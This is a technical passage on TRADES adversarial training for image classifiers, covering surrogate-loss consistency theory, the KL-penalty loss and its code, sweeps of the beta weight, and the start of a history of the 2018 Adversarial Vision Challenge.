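Zhang and colleagues concluded that the bound is tight because it exceeds the robust error by only about 0.006 to 0.007. However, that makes the bound about twice the robust error. PGD can also miss the worst point in a ball, in which case the true penalty is larger than the estimate. The test was easy, because 1s and 3s look different and almost no attack succeeded. It does not show how loose the bound becomes when the boundary error is about 40%, as it is for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

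### Does minimising a surrogate minimise robust error?

Bartlett and colleagues showed that minimising a calibrated loss leads to the lowest natural error. After 2019, several groups asked whether something similar holds for the robust error, mostly studying the worst-case loss that PGD adversarial training minimises. A loss is adversarially consistent if driving its worst-case version to its minimum always drives the robust error to its minimum.

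*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for robust error with linear models, which score an input by a weighted sum of its values. Convex losses fail where labels are close to coin flips. For any convex φ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0), so a score of zero minimises the expected loss when the two labels are equally likely. But an attacker can push an input with a score near zero to either side of the boundary, which makes it a robust error whatever its label. A classifier with a score far from zero would be wrong only half the time.

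In their simulated example, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of inputs within the attack radius of the boundary, compared with 1.2% under a non-convex ramp loss. They also found that convex losses can still be calibrated if the label probability stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 at every input, which is known as Massart's noise condition.

The original paper by Bao and colleagues also claimed that calibration is sufficient for consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) gave a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a correction. Calibration compares losses one input at a time. But robust error at an input depends on the scores throughout its ball, and neighbouring balls overlap, so a single function may not be able to give every input its best scores. Awasthi and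 colleagues also extended the negative result on calibration to one-layer neural networks and to the worst-case convex losses used in adversarial training. They concluded that the losses common in practice had no guarantee. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier and colleagues, 2022) then showed that no convex loss of the margin can be adversarially consistent.

In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) proved that, when the classifier may be any function, a loss φ is adversarially consistent if and only if some α makes the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) smaller than φ(0). No convex loss meets this condition, but the capped hinge loss does, since its average at α = 1 is 1/2 and its value at zero is 1. For the capped loss, they also proved that the excess robust error is at most proportional to the excess loss.

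Their counterexample for convex losses has coin-flip labels and inputs spread evenly over a region so small that an attacker can move any input to any other point in it. A constant classifier has a robust error of 1/2, the best possible. A classifier that scores 0.01 at the centre of the region and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 1, because the attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign. Yet its worst-case hinge loss is only 1.01, and the minimum is 1. Shrinking 0.01 towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the robust error stays at 1.

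This example exposes a failure of the PGD adversarial training objective but not of the hinge version of the 2019 bound. At λ = 1, the classifier with the tiny scores has a natural loss of 1 and a penalty slightly above 1. A constant score of 1 has the same natural loss and no penalty, so minimising the sum rules out the bad classifier. This works because φ must be at least 1 whenever the sign changes. The KL penalty used in practice lacks this property. It is close to zero when the two outputs are almost identical, even if their signs differ, so it does not rule out the bad classifier.

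Later work narrowed down when convex losses fail. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links consistency to whether the most robust classifier is essentially unique. It is not unique in the coin-flip example, where always-positive and always-negative classifiers are equally good but a classifier that answers "positive" in only part of the region is worse than both. Frank gives a more natural case, in which two classes follow bell curves of equal width. The most robust classifier stops being unique once ε reaches half the distance between their centres. Below that radius, minimising a convex loss leads to the lowest robust error, though the guaranteed rate worsens as ε approaches the limit.

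Frank also proved bounds on robust error for the losses used in adversarial training. If some classifier has zero robust error, the robust error of any *f* is at most its worst-case loss divided by φ(0), which is 1 for the hinge loss. With noisy labels, the excess robust error is still at most a constant times the excess loss if the label probabilities stay away from 1/2 after the best possible attack. In an example with probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, the constant for the hinge loss is about 5.2. Which data satisfy this condition is an open question.

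### Losses with stronger guarantees

These results concern PGD adversarial training, and most of them assume that training can choose any function. Real training searches only the functions that one network architecture can represent. Guarantees for such a restricted set *H* are called *H*-consistency guarantees. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the TRADES loss in general lacks this property. They also derived a family of smooth adversarial losses from common multi-class losses and proved that these have it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong extended the approach to losses related to cross-entropy and reported an improvement over the strongest existing method.

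*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives a fuller account of that comparison, reporting that algorithms based on the new losses outperformed TRADES on several image datasets and had substantially better natural accuracy. The developers ran these experiments themselves, and the theory does not show that *H*-consistency caused the improvement. The new losses also differ from TRADES in shape, which alone could change the results.

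*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the missing guarantee to the divergence term that TRADES has to approximate. It also criticises the general practice of attacking a surrogate during training. It makes sense to minimise an upper bound on the error, but the attacker has to maximise the error, and a point with a high surrogate loss may still be classified correctly. This problem does not arise in Theorem 3.1 with two classes and an exact search, because the hinge loss is highest where *f(X)f(X′)* is lowest, so the search finds a point across the decision boundary if one exists.

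### When the 2019 bound is a full guarantee

The later results don't contradict Theorem 3.1, which is true of every classifier, but they show that minimising its right side need not produce the most robust classifier. One reason is that the theorem compares robust error with *R\**_nat, the lowest possible natural error, rather than with the lowest achievable robust error. In slides for a December 2019 talk, Zhang and colleagues described the goal as the lowest robust error among classifiers whose natural error is within δ of the best possible. Any classifier with *R*_rob − *R\**_nat ≤ δ meets this goal to within δ, because robust error is never below *R\**_nat. But in the interval example, *R\**_nat is 0 and every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2, so the left side and the bound are always at least 1/2.

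The bound is strongest when some classifier has zero robust error on the data, for instance because the classes lie more than 2ε apart. With large enough scores, that classifier makes both the natural loss and the penalty zero, whatever the value of λ. Any method that drives the sum of the two to zero then drives the robust error to zero too. This holds for all four losses in the 2019 paper, though the exponential and logistic losses only approach zero as the scores grow. On the digits 1 and 3, a classifier can come close to zero robust error.

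This guarantee does not apply directly to a trained network, for two reasons. The theorem is about averages over the whole data distribution, and Zhang and colleagues left extending it to finite training sets for later work. The penalty also uses the true maximum over the ball, which PGD may miss, so a small measured penalty does not prove that the robust error is small.

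## From the bound to the training loss with a KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues made four changes to turn the bound into a training loss. They dropped the function ψ⁻¹, extended the loss from two classes to many, moved λ, and in their code used a KL divergence where the paper has a cross-entropy. They did not prove that the guarantee still holds after any of these changes, although a short argument recovers a weaker guarantee for some of them.

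### Dropping ψ⁻¹

For two classes, the training objective is equation 3 of the 2019 paper:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big)+\max_{X'\in B(X,\epsilon)}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}.$$

Equation 3 omits *R\**_φ and ψ⁻¹, which are on the right side of Theorem 3.1. *R\**_φ is the same for every *f*, so omitting it from this sum does not affect training. Omitting ψ⁻¹ changes the training objective unless the loss is hinge or sigmoid, where ψ(θ) = θ. With the logistic loss, an excess loss of 0.01 adds 0.12 to the theorem's bound but 0.01 to equation 3. Near its minimum, the natural loss therefore contributes much less to equation 3 than to the theorem's bound.

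Zhang and colleagues explain in a footnote that they omitted ψ⁻¹ to simplify the implementation and relied on λ to compensate. The parameter λ therefore stands in for ψ⁻¹, sets the balance between natural and boundary error, and controls how closely the penalty follows the boundary error.

Equation 3 is still an upper bound on the robust error, which is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. The natural loss is at least the natural error because all four losses in the 2019 paper are at least 1 on a wrong answer, and the penalty is at least the boundary error, as before. But equation 3 no longer measures how far a classifier is from the best possible one. If every input has an 80% chance of being positive, the logistic loss cannot fall below 0.72, although the best classifier has a natural error of 20%.

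### From two classes to many

With two classes, the sign of *f(X)f(X′)* shows whether the classifier gives *X* and *X′* the same label. A network with ten classes has ten scores per picture, so there is no single product to check. Equation 5 of the paper compares lists of probabilities instead:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big\{\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),Y\big)+\max_{X'\in B(X,\epsilon)}\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(X')\big)/\lambda\Big\}.$$

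Here *f(X)* is the list of softmax probabilities, *Y* is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and 𝓛 is a calibrated loss for many classes, such as cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues call this extension a heuristic. Calibration means that minimising the loss also minimises the number of mistakes. That justifies the natural loss but does not show that the penalty limits how often two predictions disagree.

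A cross-entropy penalty limits how often the top class changes, because the cross-entropy between the clean and perturbed predictions is at least log 2, or about 0.69, whenever it does. Suppose the top class is A on the clean picture and B on the perturbed one. Every class other than B then has a perturbed probability of at most 1/2, so its negative logarithm is at least log 2. B's can be smaller, but the perturbed probabilities of A and B multiply to at most 1/4, so their negative logarithms average at least log 2. A has the larger negative logarithm of the two, and the clean prediction gives A at least as much weight as B, so the weighted average over all classes is also at least log 2. A wrong label on the clean picture also gives a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, since the true class then has a probability of at most 1/2.

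Equation 5 with cross-entropy, divided by 0.69, is therefore an upper bound on the robust error for any number of classes if 1/λ is at least 1. The bound is loose, since a network whose class probabilities are nearly equal has a large cross-entropy even if no attack succeeds.

Equation 5 also multiplies the whole penalty by 1/λ, whereas equation 3 uses λ to rescale the scores before applying the loss. In the earlier hinge-loss example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.25 inside the loss changed the penalties of the safe and crossing inputs from 0.75 and 2 to 0 and 5. Multiplying the original penalties by 1/λ = 4 instead gives 3 and 8, which keeps their ratio the same. The results about very large and very small λ in equation 3 therefore do not automatically apply to the weight 1/λ that people tune in practice, which is called beta in the released code.

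### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL divergence in the code

The loss in the released code is

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

where *p(x)* is the network's list of probabilities for the clean picture and *p(x′)* the list for its perturbed copy. For a clean prediction *p* and a perturbed prediction *q*, cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by one sum:

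$$-\sum_i p_i\log q_i=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i+\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

This sum is the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. It is 0 if one class gets all the probability and 2.30 if ten classes get 10% each. Entropy does not depend on the perturbed picture, so the attacker finds the same worst point with either penalty. The weight update is different, because a cross-entropy penalty also pushes the network to be more confident on clean pictures, whether or not it is right, and the KL penalty does not add this pressure.

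With KL, a changed label also no longer guarantees a penalty of at least 0.69. If the clean prediction is (0.51, 0.49) and the perturbed one is (0.49, 0.51), the label has changed, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The KL penalty still gives confident predictions some protection. If the clean prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), any prediction with a different top class has a KL divergence of at least 0.147, the value for (0.45, 0.45, 0.1).

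The order of the two predictions in the code is easy to misread because PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, according to its documentation, takes the logarithm of the model's prediction first and the target second, the reverse of the usual mathematical notation. The TRADES loss in trades.py passes the perturbed prediction first and the clean one second, so the function computes KL(clean ‖ perturbed). *Friendly Adversarial Training*, a later project whose code credits the TRADES repository, also passes the perturbed prediction first. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes the penalty as KL(clean ‖ perturbed) too, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as KL(perturbed ‖ clean).

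Zhang and colleagues say that *f(X)* and *f(X′)* can be swapped in the penalty, but give no argument. Swapping them changes the loss. With a clean prediction of (0.6, 0.4) and a perturbed one of (0.99, 0.01), KL(clean ‖ perturbed) is 1.18 and KL(perturbed ‖ clean) is 0.46. The code uses KL(clean ‖ perturbed), which is large when the perturbed prediction gives almost no probability to a class that had substantial probability in the clean prediction.

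By default, the same PyTorch function averages over classes as well as images, which makes the result ten times too small on CIFAR-10. A beta of 6 would then act like a beta of 0.6. The TRADES code avoids this by summing all the terms and dividing by the number of images.

### The loss on one picture

Suppose a picture belongs to the first of three classes. The network's prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean picture and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) on the perturbed copy, so the attack has changed the predicted label.

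| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cross-entropy | −log 0.7 | 0.357 |
| KL penalty | 0.7 log(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) | 0.208 |
| TRADES loss, beta = 1 | 0.357 + 0.208 | 0.565 |
| TRADES loss, beta = 6 | 0.357 + 6 × 0.2085 | 1.608 |
| PGD adversarial training loss | −log 0.4 | 0.916 |

Swapping the two predictions in the KL term would give a penalty of 0.234. Using cross-entropy instead of KL would give 1.010, of which 0.802 is the entropy of the clean prediction.

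We can compare the losses by how they respond to a change in the network, since their raw values do not show which is better. Suppose training changes the clean prediction to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) as well, so that the network is wrong with or without an attack. The KL penalty drops to zero and the TRADES loss becomes 0.916 for every beta. This is an improvement on 1.608 at beta = 6, but worse than 0.565 at beta = 1. PGD adversarial training does not use the clean prediction, so its loss stays at 0.916.

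A better way to lower the TRADES loss is to make the perturbed prediction match the original clean one, which reduces the loss to 0.357. The gradient of the penalty pulls the two predictions towards each other, while the clean cross-entropy keeps the clean prediction near the true label.

If the picture belonged to the second class, the clean cross-entropy would be 1.609 but the KL penalty would still be 0.208. The perturbation would then turn a wrong answer into a right one, but the penalty would still pull the two predictions together, and only the clean cross-entropy would push towards the right class.

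The two methods also choose adversarial points differently. Suppose another point in the ball has the prediction (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). The true class still gets 0.4, so PGD adversarial training assigns both points the same loss. The KL divergence rises from 0.208 to 0.369, because more of the probability has moved to a class that had a low probability in the clean prediction, so the TRADES attack would choose this point over the first.

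### Algorithm 1

For each batch of pictures, the training procedure does the following:

1. Copy each picture *x* and add a small random number to every pixel: *x′* = *x* + 0.001 × Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Run *K* steps of PGD from *x′* with step size η₁, increasing the penalty instead of the loss on the true label and keeping the clean prediction fixed.
3. Update the weights with one gradient step, of size η₂, on the average over the batch of the clean cross-entropy plus 1/λ times the penalty.

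The attack needs the noise in the first step because the penalty is smallest at *x*, where the two predictions are identical. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the perturbed logit for class *i* is *q_i* − *p_i*, which is zero for every class at *x*. The sign of zero is zero, so without the noise the search would never leave *x*. PGD adversarial training does not have this problem, because the gradient of the loss on the true label is usually not zero at *x*.

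On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise of size 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. This noise produces a tiny gradient, but the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so its first move shifts almost every pixel by the full step size.

Zhang and colleagues used these settings in their main experiments:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-34-10, a wide residual network | Four convolutional and three fully connected layers |
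| ε | 0.031 | 0.3 |
| Attack step η₁ | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| Number of steps *K* | 10 | 40 |
| Learning rate η₂ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 |
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, five steps of 0.007 take a pixel from the centre of its range to the edge, so ten steps are enough to reach the edge and turn back. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks, includes this search as a separate attack. Its current code sets ε to 8/255 and the step to 2/255 by default, and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, which Algorithm 1 omits. The attack needs no labels.

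Training is listed as 100 epochs, but *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, by Pang, Yang and colleagues, reports that the TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. The paper also reports that the code uses a weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero) of 0.0002. During the attack, the code switches batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, to its test-time mode. Such details later turned out to affect measured robustness.

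With a ten-step attack, each weight update takes about twelve forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial training generally takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, and pointed to two methods from 2019 that avoid most of the extra computation.

The method is easy to add to existing code because Zhang and colleagues published a function, trades_loss, that replaces the cross-entropy in an ordinary PyTorch training loop. They suggest a beta between 1 and 10 and used 1 or 6 in their main experiments. In 2026, *SORA* still used beta = 6 and a ten-step attack to train TRADES on CIFAR-10.

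### Earlier penalties

Methods before TRADES also compared a network's predictions on a clean image and on an altered copy. These methods and TRADES differ in how they make the copy and what they compare.

| Method | How it makes the altered copy | What it does with the copy | Uses the label on the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | PGD on the label's loss | Cross-entropy with the label | Yes |
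| Stability training | Random noise | Penalises the difference from the clean prediction | No |
| Virtual adversarial training | Gradient search on the KL divergence | KL penalty | No |
| Adversarial logit pairing | PGD on the label's loss | Cross-entropy with the label, plus a penalty on the distance between outputs | Yes |
| TRADES | PGD on the KL divergence | KL penalty | No |

Stability training, from 2016, adds Gaussian noise to the picture. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack because it rarely points in the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. A CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues trained this way had 94.64% natural accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy against PGD-20 at ε = 0.031. They also contrasted TRADES with two other regularisers, a 2017 method that penalises the loss on the perturbed picture with its true label and another that penalises the gradient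 of the loss. Neither method compares the prediction on the original picture with the prediction on the perturbed one.

Virtual adversarial training is the method most similar to TRADES. Miyato and colleagues developed it for supervised and semi-supervised learning, and its penalty is also the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. This divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so both methods start from a random offset. Virtual adversarial training then usually computes one gradient and uses its direction for a perturbation of fixed L2 length. TRADES takes ten steps and can stop anywhere in the epsilon-ball, so it is better at finding the kind of perturbation used in robustness tests.

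Zhang and colleagues mention virtual adversarial training only as one of several regularisation methods whose losses lack theoretical guarantees. The other differences they list do not apply to virtual adversarial training, so the KL penalty was not new in 2019. TRADES added the derivation from a bound on robust error and a multi-step attack on the penalty. The contrast in guarantees is also weaker for the code than for the paper, because the KL penalty does not meet the conditions of Theorem 3.1.

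Adversarial logit pairing uses the label twice. It finds *x′* by attacking the loss on the true label, then trains on a weighted mixture of the losses on the clean and perturbed pictures. To this it adds the distance between the two outputs, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$\|f(X)-f(X')\|_2/\lambda .$$

The perturbed image this method trains on is thus not necessarily the one with the largest penalty. TRADES uses the same quantity for the attack and the penalty.

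The distance between logits can also be large when the predicted probabilities are identical. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give the same probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but the Euclidean distance between them is 5.2. In the instructions for their code, Zhang and colleagues warn that the penalty should use a classification-calibrated loss, which the distance in logit pairing is not.

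The TRADES penalty needs no label, so it can also be used to train on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues noted that more unlabelled images would give a better estimate of the average penalty, and other groups were already exploring the use of unlabelled data in 2019.

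## What beta controls

Beta multiplies the KL penalty in the TRADES loss, which adds that penalty to the clean cross-entropy. At a minimum of the loss, any small change to the model's weights that cuts the KL penalty by 0.01 must raise the clean cross-entropy by at least 0.01 times beta, or the total would fall. At beta = 6, the increase is at least 0.06.

Beta sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the natural loss, but only experiments can show how much natural error is traded for boundary error. An input can cross the decision boundary with almost no KL divergence, so a small penalty can go with a large boundary error. For the same reason, although robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, weighting the two losses equally with beta = 1 doesn't necessarily minimise it.

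### The extremes

At beta = 0 the penalty disappears and TRADES becomes ordinary training. When beta is very large, a network can avoid the penalty entirely by giving every picture the same prediction. For the alternating-interval example, Zhang and colleagues gave the Bayes classifier as the first limit and the always-positive classifier as the second.

The always-positive limit does not carry over to the beta in the code, because at any finite beta a slight lean towards the correct label has a lower loss than every constant prediction. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.52 at every point of the interval example. Its clean cross-entropy is 0.654. Almost every ball also contains points where the two probabilities are reversed, which makes the KL penalty 0.0032. At beta = 6 the total is 0.673. The best constant prediction, 50% for each label, has no penalty but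 a cross-entropy of 0.693. The first classifier therefore has the lower loss, although an attacker can change its answer on every input. A larger beta pushes the best probabilities closer to 50%.

### The 2019 sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller network than the WRN-34-10 of their main experiments, on CIFAR-10 at ten values of beta from 0.1 to 5. They attacked each model with PGD-20. The natural and boundary errors shown here, for eight of the ten values, are calculated from the models' accuracies using the identity.

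| Beta | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69% | 64.78% | 73.47% |
| 0.2 | 10.44% | 51.85% | 62.29% |
| 0.4 | 12.09% | 46.41% | 58.50% |
| 1 | 12.99% | 42.33% | 55.32% |
| 2 | 14.78% | 37.00% | 51.78% |
| 3 | 16.18% | 34.15% | 50.33% |
| 4 | 17.10% | 32.65% | 49.75% |
| 5 | 18.28% | 31.08% | 49.36% |

Natural error rises and boundary error falls at each step as beta increases, but the gain in robust accuracy soon shrinks relative to the loss in natural accuracy. Raising beta from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.15 points and lowered natural accuracy by 4.30. Going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by 5.96 points and lowered natural accuracy by 5.29. The last step, from 4 to 5, raised robust accuracy by only 0.39 points and lowered natural accuracy by 1.18.

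The expected error for each row is its natural error plus its boundary error times the share of inputs under attack, as with classifiers A and B earlier. With every input under attack, beta = 5 has the lowest expected error in the table. With half of them under attack, beta = 2 and beta = 3 tie at 33.3%, and beta = 5 gives 33.8%. With one input in ten under attack, beta = 0.1 gives 15.2%, well below the 21.4% for beta = 5.

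The row for beta = 0.1 is the least certain, because its robust accuracy had the largest spread in the sweep (1.17 points), and later work found that training at low beta can be unstable.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and a small convolutional network, the same sweep barely reduced natural accuracy. Between beta = 0.1 and beta = 5, robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65% while natural accuracy fell from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because MNIST is an easier task. Robust accuracy had already reached 95.65% at beta = 4.

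### How 6 became the usual value

Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues suggested a range of 1 to 10 for beta and concluded that TRADES is not very sensitive to it. The CIFAR-10 sweep supports that conclusion only loosely, since natural accuracy dropped by more than five points between beta = 1 and beta = 5, and the sweep did not go beyond 5. Zhang and colleagues did not explain why they chose 6 for their main experiments. Their best-known CIFAR-10 result, on the wide network, used beta = 6, and people who compared new methods with TRADES mostly kept that setting.

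The compute required discouraged researchers from tuning beta on wide networks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, needed 32 GPU-hours to train one WRN-34-10 with TRADES, so trying six values of beta took 192 GPU-hours. According to them, earlier researchers had tuned beta on ResNet-18 and then used the same value on much wider networks.

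They ran the missing sweep, training 34-layer wide residual networks with widening factors (multiples of the basic number of channels) of 1, 5 and 10 at six values of beta from 6 to 21, three times each. Besides the usual accuracies, they measured what they call perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same throughout the ball, whether or not the label is right. For each width, the table shows the conventional, most robust and largest settings of beta.

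| Widening factor | Beta | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 47.81% | 69.33% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 48.01% | 71.92% |
| 1 | 21 | 68.95% | 46.26% | 75.17% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 54.45% | 68.27% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 55.61% | 72.00% |
| 5 | 21 | 79.25% | 55.31% | 74.15% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 54.18% | 67.25% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 56.43% | 72.04% |
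| 10 | 21 | 81.74% | 56.07% | 72.11% |

Increasing beta raised stability at every width, but robust accuracy peaked and then fell. Wu and colleagues explain that an input is robust only if it is both stable and correctly classified. In their view, beta trades natural accuracy against stability, and robust accuracy depends on both. Past the peak, the network becomes more stable mostly on inputs that it gets wrong. For the narrowest network, raising beta from 9 to 21 lowered natural accuracy by 4.83 points and robust accuracy by 1.75.

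The best beta was twice as large for the widest network as for the narrowest. Wu and colleagues attribute this to wider networks being more sensitive to small changes in the input. They proved an upper bound on this sensitivity that grows with the square root of the width. The bound alone doesn't show that the sensitivity grows, but they also estimated it during training and found larger values in wider networks.

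The PGD-20 column overstates the benefit of retuning beta. In a separate test of the widest network, raising beta from 6 to 18 increased accuracy by 2.06 points under PGD, but by only 1.38 under FAB, 0.55 under the Carlini-Wagner attack (which targets the gap between logits) and 0.40 under Square Attack. A defence should be judged by its lowest accuracy across attacks, and by that measure 6 is not far from the best value.

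The best value also varies with the architecture. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Under PGD, beta = 12 beat both 6 and 18 for a wide DenseNet, while a narrow one did best at 6. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the widest residual network again did best at 18, reaching 32.98% compared with 30.48% at beta = 6.

The amount of training data plausibly matters too, because extra images may improve the two terms on unseen images by different amounts, but the evidence is thin. By adjusting the weight during training, Wu and colleagues beat the published TRADES model under AutoAttack by 1.65 points without extra data. With extra unlabelled images, the same adjustment beat an earlier semi-supervised method by only 0.49 points. That could mean the weight matters less when data are plentiful, but the two comparisons use different baselines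 and networks.

### Values in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use values close to the old setting. *SORA* used beta = 6, and *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) used 5 for its TRADES baseline on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For CIFAR-100, the main text of *MemLoss* gives 6, but its appendix gives 5. *MemLoss* also varied the TRADES weight between 1.5 and 4 to plot a curve of natural against robust accuracy.

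Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used beta = 5 for all five of their medical datasets, with ε = 4/255. Compared with ordinary training, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) fell by 2 to 12 points, including from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. Under AutoAttack, the networks still scored 57% to 74%, while ordinary networks scored almost nothing. They were also more accurate on images with blur, noise and other corruptions, except on the chest X-ray set. On the retinal scans, accuracy under corruption rose from 27.72% to 60.90%, so a clinic might accept the lower clean accuracy even if it expects no attacker. Mouton and colleagues report only one beta, so their results don't show whether a lower value would have kept most of this benefit with a smaller loss of clean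 accuracy.

Other losses have similar weights, but a value tuned for TRADES does not transfer to them. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which studies classifiers that can decline to answer, varies a weight that is also called beta but applies to a different robustness term. Raising this beta also shifted the balance between clean accuracy and robustness to corruptions and attacks. A second weight in the same loss had no such steady effect, and accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at intermediate values.

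### Adjusting the weight during or after training

Several methods avoid choosing beta before training, since a wrong guess means training again. A useful way to judge them is to plot natural accuracy against robust accuracy for models trained at many values of beta. A method that only finds a good beta produces a model on this curve, while one that improves the curve gives higher robust accuracy at the same natural accuracy over a range of settings.

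Wu and colleagues' method, Width Adjusted Regularization, changes beta during training. They first tuned a very thin network, which took 18 GPU-hours, and found a best beta of 6. At the end of its training, the clean loss was 30 times the penalty. When they trained a wider network, they raised beta if this ratio was below 30 and lowered it if it was above. For WRN-34-10, beta ended at 16.43, with 56.46% robust accuracy under PGD-20, against 56.43% for the best of six fixed values. The procedure took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. It saves time but only finds a point on the same curve. Its 1.65-point lead over the published TRADES model under AutoAttack may also be partly due to a different learning-rate schedule.

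The same experiments suggest that another loss could give a better trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues also added a weight to PGD adversarial training that multiplies the rise in cross-entropy from the clean image to the perturbed one. On the widest network, doubling this weight raised accuracy against PGD-20 from 50.12% to 55.78%, while natural accuracy fell only from 85.62% to 85.41%. TRADES at beta = 6 was lower on both measures, but PGD-20 was the only attack in this comparison.

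A network can also take the weight as an input. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained one network on a mixture of clean and adversarial cross-entropy, drawing the adversarial share for each image at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Small extra layers turn the share into a scale and an offset for each channel. After training, the user can change the balance by setting the share, without retraining.

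The first version failed on SVHN, where its robust accuracy stayed near 62% for every share from 0.1 to 1 and its natural accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, because the average signals inside the network differ sharply between training on clean pictures alone and training that includes any adversarial pictures. They gave the network two sets of normalisation statistics, one for a share of zero and one for all other shares. A single network then ranged from 94.43% natural and 62.16% robust accuracy to 97.07% natural and 37.32% robust accuracy. It also worked for shares absent from training, such as 0.15 and 0.7.

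The resulting curve was close to that of separately trained networks, and in places slightly above it. So the method mainly replaces many training runs with one, and the trade-off stays about the same. Wang and colleagues used the PGD adversarial training loss and wrote that the approach is also compatible with TRADES. All four of their attacks use gradients, so their tests could have missed gradient masking.

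Weights can also differ between pictures. Mahdi and colleagues keep each picture's perturbed copy from the previous epoch and add a second KL penalty on it to the TRADES loss. Unlike the original penalty, this one needs the label, because its weight is 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the true class on the old copy. The weight is 0.2 if *p* is 0.9 and 1.8 if *p* is 0.1, so training concentrates on old attacks that still work.

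With ResNet-18 and AutoAttack, the results were:

| Dataset | TRADES, natural / robust | With the extra penalty, natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.85% / 48.84% | 83.08% / 49.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.26% / 21.98% | 56.81% / 24.24% |
| SVHN | 90.49% / 49.65% | 90.10% / 51.58% |

Natural and robust accuracy both rose on both CIFAR sets, which changing beta alone would not normally achieve. Mahdi and colleagues also varied beta for both methods on CIFAR-10 and reported higher robustness for theirs at similar natural accuracy. This is better evidence of an improved trade-off than a comparison at one setting. However, the gain on CIFAR-10 is under one point, and they chose which training epoch to report by its robustness on the test set, which favours lucky results for either method. Their test at ε = 12/255 is harder to interpret because they used beta = 2.5 for their method and 6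 for TRADES. Their method had three points higher natural accuracy, but a lower beta would probably have raised it for TRADES too.

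## 2018 to 2020: the first results and the attacks that followed

TRADES had its first public test in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, two months before the paper appeared. The contest, part of the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested image classifiers against attack programs from other teams.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) let attackers see only the label a model gave to an input. The main reason was gradient masking, since an attack that uses only labels needs neither gradients nor confidence scores. Such an attack is also closer to what an outsider could do to a real product.

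An attack could query the model up to 1,000 times for each picture. Models had to be deterministic and classify each picture without reference to earlier ones, so that they could not memorise the originals and recognise altered copies. Participants trained their models on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The organisers tested the models on secret photographs that they had collected themselves.

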